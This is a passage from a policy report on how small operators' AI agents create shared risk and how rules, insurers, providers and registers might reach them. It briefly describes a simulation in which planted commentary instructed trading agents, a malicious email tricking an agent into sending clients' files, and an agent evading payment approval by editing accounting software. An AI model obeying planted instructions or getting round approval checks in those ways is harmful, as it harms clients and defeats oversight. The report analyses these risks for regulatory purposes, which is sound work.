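Several things could spoil the results. Some firms may stop hiring at 249 employees to stay under the threshold, which would create a cluster just below it. Others will prepare early because they have known about the duties for years, so data collection should start well before December 2027. The EU has already postponed the duties once and could do so again. The effect may also be small. If 20% of firms buy this kind of work from small contractors, detecting a rise to 25% would take roughly 1,100 firms on each side of the threshold, and detecting a rise to 22% would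 take more than 6,000 on each side.

Outcome data would be the hardest to get. Invoices rarely mention an agent, and developers' usage logs often don't show which client an agent worked for. The study would need both, and a statistics office or another body that could keep them confidential would have to match them. Deployers need to keep a high-risk system's logs for only six months, so researchers would have to collect them throughout the study. Internet scans would be a cheap supplement. *Ollama in the Wild* found 152,137 addresses in a year of daily scans for exposed servers. The same method could reveal a jump in self-hosted models when the duties begin, though usually not who was running them.

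Researchers would also need to measure harm, which a count of tasks doesn't capture. With the participants' consent, they could send the same made-up job applications to the firms' agents and the contractors' agents, then count how often each wrongly rejected a candidate or exposed personal data. The ratio of the two error rates would be a first estimate of k for one kind of task.

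## Where would systemic exposure from small operators' agents lie?

Much of the systemic exposure would lie in the components that small operators share. Ten thousand freelancers may have separate clients, but their risks aren't independent, because many of them rent the same models, run the same agent program, install add-ons from the same registry and use the same cloud hosts and payment services. A fault in one of these can reach everyone who uses it on the same day. The losses might then fall on other parties, depending on who can pay and what insurance covers.

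### What small operators share

Insurers have studied these dependencies because a shared fault would bring them thousands of claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have about 80% of the model market, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A few financial technology platforms handle agents' payments.

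The 80% figure probably describes larger businesses better than small operators, since Chinese open-weight models made up more than half of OpenRouter's traffic by mid-2026. But small operators are concentrated in other ways, most obviously in their use of OpenClaw.

Shared faults have already occurred on a small scale. In 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. Trout and colleagues note that security researchers, not criminals, discovered most of the known flaws. Attacks that could hit every developer's agents at once, such as malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, have so far appeared only in demonstrations.

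Most companies that build applications on these models keep a backup provider. A freelancer is less likely to have one. Even a good backup helps mainly when a model goes offline, because if the model keeps running but behaves badly, the software gets no signal to switch.

### Ten thousand operators, one average

Suppose 10,000 small operators each have a 1% chance of a harmful failure each year. If their failures are independent, about 100 operators fail each year, give or take 10. If the only danger is a shared component with a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still 100 a year, but all 10,000 operators fail together about once a century.

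Reality lies somewhere between these extremes. For N operators with a failure probability p, and a correlation ρ between any two operators' failures, the typical swing around the average (the standard deviation) is:

**Typical swing = √( N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ] )**

| Correlation between two operators (ρ) | Average failures a year | Typical swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
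| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice by comparing a few freelancers, yet it makes the swing ten times as large. Adding more operators doesn't help much. With a million independent operators, the swing would be 1% of the average, but a correlation of 0.01 would keep it at about 100%. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar result for agents that share a model: their worst-case losses stay above a floor, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve System, stress that their numbers are illustrative.

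Spreading operators across several components makes failures smaller but more frequent. If five independent components each served 2,000 operators and failed once a century, one of them would fail about every 20 years, taking down 2,000 operators. Cloud hosts and insurers might cope with that more easily than with all 10,000 operators failing at once every century.

Different models may not be independent, however. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 invented trading situations. They set aside the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the rest matched. More capable models behaved more alike, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Averaging over many models could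 remove only about half of a single model's variance. But seven models make only 21 pairs, so the test could have missed a modest effect of sharing a provider. It also measured only similarity in judgement, not shared technical faults, and an outage at one company still leaves the others running.

A component also becomes a better target for attackers as more operators share it. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and earns $500 from each operator it reaches. It loses $500,000 if it reaches 1,000 operators but makes a profit of $4 million if it reaches 10,000, although none of them would be worth attacking alone. Nagaraj and Lee show that operators whose systems can infect each other spend too little on prevention, because each ignores the harm it passes on to the others.

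They also conclude that monitoring cannot protect against irreversible harm, but this assumes that nobody can intercept the harmful action in time. Design can sometimes make interception possible. After PocketOS lost its database, Railway made such deletions reversible, which also protected its other customers. A fix to a shared component can therefore reach as many users as a fault in it.

### OpenClaw's registry of add-ons

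OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are mostly written instructions that tell an agent how to use its tools. Anyone can publish a skill in the public registry, and an agent that installs a bad one may follow its instructions with full access to the owner's files.

OpenClaw's skill registry nearly doubled between March and June 2026, and Xiong and Zhang found that 63% of its 65,175 skills were created in March and April. The number of new skills then fell sharply, and changes to OpenClaw's own code dropped from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June. Because the registry was still growing slowly, OpenClaw had more to maintain and fewer people working on it.

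The top tenth of skills drew 46.93% of all downloads. The top 1%, about 650 skills, drew 21% and averaged about 20,000 downloads each, compared with a median of 515 across the registry. Downloads don't show how many people use a skill, but a harmful change to a popular one could reach far more operators than a change to a typical one. Because downloads are so concentrated, reviewers could cover about a fifth of them by checking only the top 1% of skills. At two hours per skill, that would take about 1,300 hours, compared with 130,000 for the whole registry.

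Few users seem to review skills at present. About 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, although 85% of the readable skills contained text suggesting that they used sensitive powers, such as running commands on the owner's computer. Xiong and Zhang did not run the skills, so they did not confirm that the skills used these powers.

Three automated scanners check the registry, and their results often differ. Of the 61,990 skills that all three covered, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. Xiong and Zhang then had two reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results.

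| Scanner | Share of worrying skills it flagged | Share of its flags that were right | Share of acceptable skills it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner based on a language model | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Static analysis (rules applied to the files) | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal (combines many antivirus programs) | 25% | 51% | 85% |

Even among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers thought a person should take a closer look at 24%, though this doesn't mean those skills are malicious. The rates come from only the 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archived copy, so they may not hold for the whole registry. They are still a good reason for a freelancer not to treat a clean scan as proof that a skill is safe.

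### Could individuals' agents cause a bank run?

An agent told to keep someone's savings safe has a reason to move them out of a bank at the first sign of trouble. If thousands of agents use the same model and read the same news, they may all withdraw within minutes. The bank has lent out most of its deposits, so it must sell assets at a loss to raise the cash, which gives the remaining depositors a reason to leave. The bank may not anticipate the run, because a transfer made by an agent can look just like one made by the customer.

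Human behaviour can be correlated without anyone intending it, as in a bank run. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, though each was only trying to protect their own money. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* overlooks such cases when it treats correlated behaviour by humans as always intentional.

Small banks would be the most exposed to individuals' agents. If agents moved $5,000 for each of 100,000 customers, their bank would lose $500 million. That is a quarter of the deposits at a bank with $2 billion, but 0.02% at one with $2.5 trillion. Deposit insurance, which covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each US bank, removes much of the reason to flee a weak bank, but it doesn't stop agents from moving deposits out of a healthy bank at the same time because another bank offers a better interest rate.

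The most direct evidence is a simulation in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026). Fifteen AI depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. They could see the bank's overall position one round late but could not talk to each other. The bank failed in 77% of runs, and with four of the seven models tested it failed every time. When depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate dropped to 26%.

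These percentages don't predict how often real banks would fail. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which failure was possible, and every depositor in a simulation run used the same model. No people took part, so the simulation can't show whether agents are quicker than human depositors to join a bank run.

Correlated trading can help keep prices accurate. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, replacing random traders with AI agents kept prices closer to an asset's true value when the agents had accurate information. But when every agent read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors in an all-AI market rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would obey planted instructions. Small operators' agents that read the open web could encounter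 such instructions too.

Few individuals' agents move money on their own yet. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in the speech *Agents of change* that consumers have mostly used agents for recommendations and still make the payments themselves. Technology and payment firms are working to automate those payments. *AgentBank* (2026), which proposes a blockchain-based bank for AI agents, describes several existing systems that let agents pay for data and services. It also warns that automated depositors make bank runs a greater concern.

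Central banks are studying correlated behaviour, but mostly among financial firms. The Bank of England is running simulations that focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is also working with Germany's central bank on the Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos* (2026). In that project, the institution, which central banks own, will observe AI agents managing portfolios in a simulated market.

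In June the Financial Stability Board consulted on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in which it warned that dependence on a few providers could push institutions towards the same behaviour in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker. The Board has since settled on 12 practices, but it addresses them to financial institutions, and a household's agent can move deposits without any financial institution having chosen, tested or noticed it.

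### Who would bear the losses?

Losses from small operators' agents could settle in three places.

| Who bears the loss | When this is most likely | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Small operators and their victims | The operator lacks insurance, or the policy excludes the fault | Operators have few assets, so victims bear the rest |
| Large firms that deal with the agents | Agents misuse the firm's accounts, payments or hosting | Spending caps and reversible actions |
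| Model providers | Victims trace the fault to the model and a court holds the provider liable | Contract terms and the difficulty of proof |

Suppose each of the 10,000 operators has $30,000 in assets and each failure does $50,000 of harm to clients. In a year with 100 independent failures, operators can pay up to $3 million and clients bear at least $2 million. If all 10,000 fail together, clients bear at least $200 million.

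Small operators may have no insurance against a fault that hits them all at once. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents sits in ordinary policies that don't mention AI or charge for its risk. Insurers are now adding exclusions, including for large outages at model providers, and capping AI cover at low amounts. A freelancer could therefore be insured for her own mistake but not for a shared fault.

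Large firms would bear some losses even if they ran no agents themselves, much as banks stayed exposed to the nonbanks they lent to. Railway recovered one customer's database after the PocketOS incident. If 2,000 customers lost theirs on the same day and each recovery took an engineer three hours, the work would take 6,000 hours. Payment firms' exposure is uncertain because, as Breeden notes, authorities and industry still have to settle who is liable when an agent makes a mistaken payment.

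Model providers could pay far more than freelancers could, and victims could easily find them. But victims would have to show that the model caused the harm, rather than, for example, the broad permissions the operator gave it. Trout and colleagues point out that a single court ruling could also change every provider's liability at once. Holding providers liable would move the exposure from thousands of poor operators to a few rich companies. If one of those companies withdrew its model in response, all its customers would lose access at the same time.

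Under present insurance practice, small operators and their victims seem likely to bear most of the losses from a fault that many agents share. This is an inference from who can pay and who is insured, since no large failure of this kind has yet tested it.

### What providers can see

A model provider can notice a shared fault that no single operator would recognise. If a provider's 10,000 customers together have 100 independent failures a year, it should expect about two a week. Forty similar failures in one afternoon would stand out to the provider, but each affected operator would see only one failed job and might blame their own settings. Trout and colleagues suggest that providers could also give insurers data on how policyholders use their models.

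A provider will see the pattern only if it looks for it. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after its security tests went wrong, so a search on that scale is possible, but it may come only after the harm. A provider also sees only what passes through its model. It may see an agent send a deletion command without learning that the command destroyed a client's only copy of the data. Each provider sees even less when an operator switches between developers' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

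When operators run open-weight models on their own machines, nobody has even this partial view across operators. The model's developer receives no record of what the agents do. Companies that run the websites, registries and payment services the agents use may see some of their activity. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, argues that payment systems could be a practical place to monitor agents. Monitoring payments would miss an agent that leaks files or writes faulty code without paying for anything.

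Open-weight models prevent one kind of shared failure but make shared flaws harder to fix. No developer can break every copy with a bad update, and no government order can switch off every copy overnight, as one did with Fable 5. But a provider that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once, whereas operators who run their own copies have to hear about the flaw and install the fix themselves.

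## Should rules follow the activity or the firm?

Activity-based regulation applies to anyone who carries out a given activity, whatever their size or type. Entity-based regulation applies to a firm based on what it is, such as one with a banking licence or revenue above a certain level. Activity-based rules seem the natural remedy for risk migration, because work that moves from a bank to a freelancer stays under the same rule. Economists and lawyers who have compared the two approaches in finance mostly recommend a mixture. For agents, activity-based rules are more attractive because so many operators are small, but the number of operators also makes the rules harder to enforce.

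### Nine combinations of activity and operator

In 2014 the IMF illustrated the choice with a grid of four activities and three types of firm. A rule on one type of firm stops applying to an activity that moves to another type. A rule on the activity itself still applies after that move, but not if firms switch to a different activity with a similar economic result.

The grid below applies the idea to agents using two hypothetical rules, one for everything that banks do with agents and one for payments that anyone's agent sends.

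| What the agent does | Bank | Ten-person firm | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends payments | Both rules | Payment rule | Payment rule |
| Changes software on others' systems | Bank rule | Neither | Neither |
| Contacts consumers | Bank rule | Neither | Neither |

Together, the two rules cover five of the nine combinations. If a bank hires a ten-person firm whose agent sends payments, the payment rule still applies to that firm. If the bank hires the firm to update software instead, neither rule applies.

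An agent could also get around the payment rule. Suppose it needs a person's approval to pay a supplier. It could instead edit the client's accounting software so that the next scheduled payment goes to that supplier. The supplier would be paid even though the agent had only edited software.

*Shadow Banking Around the Globe* (Valckx, Amidzic and colleagues, 2014), the IMF chapter that contains the grid, recommends regulating both activities and firms. It also calls for regulators to fill gaps in the data first, because most countries lacked even totals for many nonbank activities. Regulators know even less about agent tasks.

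### Risks that come from combining activities

A firm that funds 30-year loans with savings that people can withdraw tomorrow can run out of cash, though neither making such loans nor holding such savings is especially dangerous by itself. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) give this combined risk as their main reason for keeping entity rules at the centre of financial regulation.

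Borio and colleagues classify rules by what they constrain. An activity rule constrains one activity regardless of what else the firm does, as a technical standard for processing payments would. An entity rule constrains a combination of activities, as a capital requirement does by comparing a bank's funding with the riskiness of its loans. They prefer activity rules when an activity can break down even though the firms that perform it are sound, and entity rules when a firm's failure would cause its activities to fail too.

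Their classification leaves open who has to obey a rule, which matters more for migration than how the rule is classified. They count a cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house as an activity rule, but note that in practice such caps may apply only to banks, which gives lenders a way to avoid them. A rule about agents' payments would have the same weakness if it applied only to banks' agents.

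Agents can also become dangerous through combinations of powers. If an agent reads email from strangers, opens clients' files and sends messages, one malicious email could trick it into sending the files to an attacker. Removing any of those three powers would stop that attack, but a rule that covered only the sending of messages might not address the danger. Unlike a bank's mix of loans and deposits, this combination can exist on a freelancer's laptop, where a rule for large firms would not apply. A rule for every operator whose agent has all three powers would cover the freelancer too, for example by requiring a person to approve any file the agent sends.

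### The case for more entity rules

In *Regulating fintech*, Restoy (2021) rejects the slogan "same activity, same regulation" as a general principle. Restoy, then chairman of the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, points out that one activity can carry different risks at different firms. A company that lends its own money mainly endangers itself, but a bank that lends deposits can endanger the financial system. Stricter rules for the bank are therefore justified even though both make loans.

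Restoy wants more entity rules, especially for large technology companies. These companies combine many services, and some supply the cloud computing that banks rely on, so a breakdown at one company could interrupt many services at once. But he prefers activity rules for protecting consumers and preventing money laundering, because he sees no reason to treat providers differently in those areas.

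*Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) goes further in arguing for singling out individual firms. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of senior US regulators, can designate a nonbank as a danger to the financial system and place it under Federal Reserve supervision. It designated four firms after the 2008 crisis, including the insurer AIG, and later reversed all four decisions.

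AIG is a clear example of what rules based only on activity would miss. One part of the group sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, and another lent out securities in return for cash. In 2008 the buyers of protection demanded cash collateral while the borrowers of securities wanted their cash back. Limits that looked reasonable for each business alone could still have left AIG short of cash when both groups demanded it at once.

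Kress and colleagues also think regulators can identify a dangerous firm more easily than a dangerous activity, because firms can arrange short-term borrowing in almost endless ways. Designation also gives a firm a reason to reduce its own risk. AIG and GE Capital both restructured and lost the designation.

Kress and colleagues prefer activity rules for risks spread across many small firms. Their example is the small mortgage lenders that helped cause the 2008 crisis. Few of those lenders mattered individually, but they were dangerous together because they had nearly identical business models. Similarly, no freelancer will be as important as AIG was, but ten thousand freelancers who run the same agent program could be dangerous together. Entity rules would suit the company whose model or program they all depend on.

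US policy on nonbanks has switched back and forth between the two approaches. In March 2026 the Council proposed dropping its 2023 guidance and largely restoring the first Trump administration's activities-first approach, according to *Back to the Future* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise. Under the proposal, the Council would designate a firm only if activity rules could not or did not deal with the risk, as CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) explains.

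Kress and colleagues objected to the same approach in 2019 because the Council can only recommend activity rules to other agencies, each of which covers part of the market. The researchers would instead give one regulator authority over an activity wherever it takes place. That would be even harder to arrange for AI agents, since payments, software and marketing mostly fall under different authorities.

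### An activity rule can favour small operators

Activity rules can treat firms differently. Borio and colleagues argue that a rule meant to protect the whole system should be stricter for firms that do more of an activity, since their mistakes affect more people. They accept that this puts the largest firms at a competitive disadvantage.

Suppose a regulator requires a $2 human check on every agent payment, but only for operators that send more than 1% of all agent payments. The rule follows the activity, yet it gives a large operator a reason to pass payments to smaller ones, just as a revenue threshold would. Applying the check to everyone would remove that incentive, but a freelancer who sends ten payments a month would face the same requirement as a bank that sends ten million. The regulator must weigh the harm that one large operator could cause against the chance that payments will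 move to smaller operators.

### Regulating AI developers as firms

The best-developed argument for entity-based AI regulation concerns developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for companies that spend heavily on advanced AI, with $1 billion a year on research and development as an illustrative threshold. These rules would take priority over rules triggered by a model's properties or uses.

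Their main objection to model-based rules is that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations set as a threshold in a California bill that year. Models like this also do better with more computing power for each answer, which a training threshold doesn't measure. It is also unclear which training operations to count, for example whether to include those that produced artificial training data.

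A rule triggered directly by dangerous capabilities would avoid the counting problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would discourage developers from looking for such capabilities. They add that some risks aren't specific to any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage the company's security, or dozens of small models might do together what none could do alone. Regulators could address all of these by examining the company as a whole.

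Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker's later actions rarely make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous, but a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. A widely used AI system similarly needs continuous monitoring because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have two main objections to use-based rules. The first is that a model may develop a tendency to deceive during training, which the people who use it can rarely detect or correct. The second is that legislators have to define the uses in advance, which can burden a huge number of harmless ones. A Texas bill considered in early 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or other services. It defined a decision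 so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, although they say the bill exempted small businesses that use AI. Larger employers would still have faced the problem.

Gardhouse and colleagues agree that regulation should not be based on a model or system alone. But they object that rules confined to large developers, such as the new California and New York laws, may miss highly capable agents that smaller organisations build or run. They would look at the tools, permissions and connections to other systems that give an agent its power. They would also draw on the law that already applies where agents are used, including contract law, liability law and financial regulation.

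Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to many organisations behind the frontier, rules on the largest developers would be necessary but may not be enough. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. They think restrictions on using or possessing powerful models might help, but would threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

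Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument depends on there being only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, all with large budgets and easy to identify. Deployers are far more numerous, so the argument does not settle how to regulate them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect frontier companies to build and control most of the widely used systems, at least for now. That fits a bank using a developer's own agent better than it fits MJ Rathbun, which ran on free software. A government could regulate large developers as firms and still have to decide whether its rules for deployers should apply to the firm, such as a bank, or to the activity, such as making a payment.

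### Defining the activity

An activity rule for agents needs a definition of the activity that is neither too broad nor too narrow. "Changing software on others' systems" covers both fixing a typo on a client's website and deleting the client's database. "Deleting a database" is more precise, but it doesn't cover replacing every record with a blank.

The difference affects costs as well as coverage. Suppose a freelancer's agent makes 1,000 software changes a month, of which five could permanently destroy data, and a person needs two minutes to check each change. A broad rule that requires checking every change takes about 33 hours a month, which costs $2,000 at $60 an hour. A narrow rule that covers only the five dangerous changes takes ten minutes and costs $10. Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about the Texas bill applies much more to the broad rule than to the narrow one.

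Lawmakers also have to decide whether the rule applies only when an agent does the work. If it does, an operator could have somebody click "approve" without reading anything and say that a person made the decision. A rule on all irreversible deletions of other people's data, by people or software, would remove the need to define an agent, but it would also burden people who have never used one.

Another option is to limit how independently an agent may act in each setting. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring three traits inside the model: how firmly it holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could then allow less independence in critical infrastructure than in research, for example. Boddy and Joseph have not tested the method on real agents. It also requires access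 to the model's internal workings, and someone running an open-weight model on their own machine could probably switch the limits off. The method would not measure an agent's permissions either, and an agent that scores low on all three traits can still do great damage if it has the password to a production database.

### Detecting it

Payments are probably the easiest of the three activities to detect, because a bank or payment company records each one. The record may not show whether a customer or an agent sent the payment, so a rule that covered both would be simpler to enforce.

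Consumers who receive an agent's messages can complain, but a complaint about one email provides little evidence of how the agent chose its recipients. As in Voroshilov's simulation, an investigator would need the agent's search records, which a small operator may not keep.

Changes to software are harder to detect from outside, because an agent can log in with the same password as the person who runs it. The owner of the affected system can notice them more easily. Matplotlib required a human behind every contribution, which was in effect a private activity rule, and Shambaugh could apply it without knowing who ran the agent MJ Rathbun. The rule kept the agent's code out but gave him no control over what it published afterward.

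### Enforcing it against thousands

Regulators already struggle to hire enough people to oversee large companies. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which had little connection to enforcement. The independent experts who led the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI wanted 200 people working on the AI Act. A German draft law proposed 100 full-time staff for the national authority.

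If 100 inspectors checked only small operators and each completed 40 inspections a year, they would complete 4,000 a year. In a country with 200,000 such operators, each could expect an inspection once every 50 years.

Fines would have to be very large to make up for such rare inspections. A freelancer who skips a $2 check on 1,000 tasks a year saves $2,000. With a one-in-50 chance of inspection each year, the fine would need to exceed $100,000 to outweigh that saving. Fines also have the same judgment-proof problem as damages. If she has only $30,000, her expected loss is at most $600 a year, so she still gains by breaking the rule.

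Uneven enforcement can also bring back the incentive that an activity rule should remove. Restoy reports a sense that supervisors apply money-laundering rules more strictly to banks than to other providers, even though the written requirements are much the same. He suggests this is partly because banks are larger and partly because different authorities supervise different types of firm. As with leveraged lending, a difference in supervision alone could move agent work to freelancers.

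Inspections would not guarantee much even if they happened. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* criticises the EU AI Act's detailed procedures because compliance tends to become box-ticking. A small operator could download a standard risk document, sign it and leave the agent's permissions unchanged. A check that blocks a dangerous action would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

### Do rules for every size favour large suppliers?

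Applying a rule to everyone could also push business the other way, towards large companies. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies to small organisations as well as large ones.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising services, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites cut their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from suppliers that use personal data, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

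A large supplier's share can rise in this way even if it gains no customers. Suppose websites have 100 connections to suppliers, 40 of them to the largest. If they drop 15 connections, all to smaller suppliers, the largest has 40 of the remaining 85, and its share rises from 40% to about 47%.

In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Even websites that served audiences outside the EU and did not have to obey the law cut their connections to technology suppliers. The law therefore affected businesses it did not cover, which makes those websites an imperfect comparison group for measuring its effect.

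In Johnson and colleagues' data, overall supplier use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018. The effect persisted among advertising suppliers, the category that regulators examined most closely. This fits the idea that enforcement mattered more than the text of the law, although advertising also depends heavily on personal data and might have reacted differently anyway.

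If agent rules worked the same way, a freelancer might switch from a small software maker to a large one that could supply the required documents. Large suppliers may well be safer, but more operators would then depend on the same few companies and could fail together. The GDPR studies measured which suppliers websites chose, not whether the websites grew or closed. They are therefore better evidence about the market for models and agent software than about whether banks would win work back from freelancers.

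### What mixed designs would cover

The table applies the main proposals to the grid for agents. All but the last two were designed for finance, so extending them to agents is an inference.

| Proposal | What it would cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Valckx and colleagues: regulate activities and firms | Banks in all three activities, and everyone in the activities that regulators choose | Small operators in any other activity |
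| Borio and colleagues: use both kinds of rule to reinforce each other | Banks' combined activities, plus payments by everyone if a breakdown in payments could spread | Dangerous combinations at small operators |
| Restoy: activity rules to protect consumers and stop money laundering, entity rules for wider risks | Everyone who sends payments or contacts consumers, plus banks and large technology companies as firms | Software changes by small operators |
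| Kress and colleagues: designate dangerous firms and put one regulator in charge of activities | Any firm whose failure would spread, plus activities that many small firms carry out in the same way | Harm too local to threaten the system |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: regulate large developers, with a smaller role for other rules | The main suppliers of models to all nine combinations | How operators set up their agents, and models from smaller developers |
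| Gardhouse and colleagues: focus on tools and permissions, and use existing law | Potentially all nine combinations | Enforcement when nobody can find the operator |

Restoy's division of labour fits agents fairly well. A consumer needs the same protection from a misleading message whether a bank's agent or a freelancer's sent it, so an activity rule makes sense. A bank's agent may also have access to millions of accounts, which justifies extra duties for the bank. Those duties could still drive some work away from the bank, but the activity rule would still cover it.

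A regulator could also set the threshold by what an agent can access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what should be scrutinized and what regulators can measure. For deployers, that might mean stricter duties for anyone whose agent can alter records on more than 10,000 people. Operators could avoid the duties by restricting their agents' access, which would make the agents safer. They could also divide the records among several small contractors, so the regulator would have to treat contractors that work for the same client as one operator.

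Software changes by small operators are the hardest part of the grid to cover. MJ Rathbun's attempted contribution falls in that part, and PocketOS's lost database very probably does too. A workable activity rule would have to be narrow, perhaps limited to the irreversible deletion of other people's data. It would also have to be enforced at the system that carries out the deletion, because no regulator could watch every operator who might order one.

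## Which tools could reach operators that no supervisor examines?

Small operators rent models, install software, log in to other people's systems and take payments, so a rule can reach them through the companies they depend on, without an inspection. It can also work through insurers before an accident or courts afterwards. None of these routes would reach every operator. Duties on model providers stop working when an operator runs an open-weight model, but a check at the system the agent acts on still works, because the deletion command or payment has to arrive there whichever model produced it.

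### Model providers and hosts

A law could make model providers verify who their customers are, look for signs of misuse and cut off customers who cause harm. A regulator would then supervise perhaps a few dozen providers instead of hundreds of thousands of operators.

Congress has paid more attention to shutting down AI models than to cutting off individual customers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI firms to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Those firms would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to suspend their powerful systems. Such orders could help if a model had a dangerous flaw, but they are far too broad for dealing with one careless freelancer.

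An identity check would take a small operator a few minutes and some privacy would be lost. Monitoring could be more burdensome, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones when harmful use is rare. Suppose a provider has a million small operators as customers, and 1,000 of them run harmful agents. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful operators and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 operators correctly and 9,990 by mistake. If the provider suspended everyone it flagged, about 11 in 12 of the suspended operators would be harmless. If staff reviewed each case first, at 15 minutes per case, the reviews would take about 2,700 hours.

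An operator can weaken these checks by switching between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. A provider may see only the account of a marketplace such as OpenRouter, so the duty would have to cover resellers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine avoids the checks completely. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that users can also remove the safety limits from such models.

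Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and that businesses face penalties for buying access without checking the registration. She leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should also have to check. She wrote that open-weight models were too small to count as frontier models, but the best of them now trail closed models by only a few months, which makes the question more important.

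Hosts and software makers can make harmful actions harder to carry out, whichever model an agent runs. Railway, for example, protects its customers by making deletions reversible. A software maker could also build in a check before each email, like the one that worked in Voroshilov's Hong Kong simulation.

Safe defaults reach operators who never change their settings. If 100,000 operators install a program and 80% leave its settings alone, a safer default covers 80,000 of them. The 100 inspectors imagined earlier, making 4,000 inspections a year, would need 20 years to visit that many. Operators who can edit free software can remove its safeguards, though careless ones mostly won't bother. It is harder to decide who must provide the safe defaults, since a free program may have no company behind it that a regulator could fine.

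### Registering agents

With a public register of agents, somebody in Shambaugh's position could look up who is responsible for an agent. Hadfield compares it to company registration. A business that operates in a US state has to name somebody who can receive legal papers, so a customer can sue without tracking down the shareholders.

Her proposal would tie each agent to a person or business that answers for it. To do that, a register would need to record at least:

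- a lasting identifier for the agent
- the person or business responsible for it
- an address for legal papers
- whether the registration is still valid

If lawmakers later let agents own property and sign contracts in their own names, the register would also have to link each agent to its assets and legal obligations.

Suppose a freelancer's agent offers to update a shop's website. The shop's software looks up the agent's identifier, finds the freelancer's name and a valid registration, and grants access. If the agent then wipes the customer list, the shop knows whom to sue. If the agent keeps breaking the rules, the government can revoke its registration, and the next shop that looks it up should turn it away. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". It works only if those dealing with the agent check its registration, so she suggests making the check a legal obligation, much as employers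 must verify that a new employee may work in the country.

Registration might require only an hour's work and a small fee, but a hobbyist whose home address would become public may care more about the loss of privacy. One solution, already used in company registers, is to name a representative who accepts legal papers.

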